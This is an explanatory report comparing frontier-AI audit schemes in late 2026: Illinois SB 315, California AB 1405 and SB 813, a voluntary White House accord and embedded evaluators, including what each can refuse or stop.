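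Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of the largest developers of advanced AI models. From 2028, SB 315 requires them to hire an auditor every year who has technical expertise in the safety of such models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer chooses the auditor, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that neither may have a financial interest in the other and that payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, and the developer must publish a summary of the report.

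Another law firm, Akerman, points out that the law does not, on its face, let Illinois decide which models are good or bad. An auditor checks whether developers follow their own protocols, so a developer with a weak safety plan could pass the audit by following it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. New York's law has the same maximum.

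California regulates the auditors instead. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. From 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to register. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past year, was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules.

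The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher grade of auditor, called an independent verification organisation, which must disclose funding that could affect its independence. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, but SB 813 gives them some reason to choose one, because a court may consider the audit in a lawsuit over harm from a model. In August, legislators removed a proposed state commission and minimum safety standards from the bill, a change that the software industry group BSA welcomed. California can therefore remove a careless auditor, but that power does not determine how safe a model has to be.

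The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Each company promises to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess its safety controls and to have an independent board committee make sure it fixes any problems. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies will meet to agree on standards.

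Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter requirements, but her objection follows from the ordinary incentives of a certifier whose client chooses the examiner and the scope.

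| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | What it can refuse or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | The auditor can report a breach, and the attorney general can seek a penalty |
| California AB 1405 | Registration compulsory from 2029 | The state can bar an auditor from covered audits |
| California SB 813 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The state can refuse or withdraw an auditor's higher grade |
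| White House accord | Signed and voluntary | The auditor can report to the board's committee, and the company decides what to do |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledges and proposals | Depends on the powers that developers or governments give them |

Embedded evaluators would work inside a laboratory instead of visiting once a year. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Newsom ordered officials to advise him by 16 November on whether verification organisations should work on site at the leading developers.

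An embedded evaluator could notice problems that a company leaves out of its documents, but might also come to depend on the company's goodwill. The General Electric engineers at Peach Bottom were in much the same position. The operators resented them, and their complaints to managers achieved little. They succeeded because they could go to a regulator that had the power to shut the plant. Under the Illinois, California and White House schemes, an evaluator has no such regulator to turn to. Newsom's order also asked for advice on a government-verified "kill switch" for the most advanced models.
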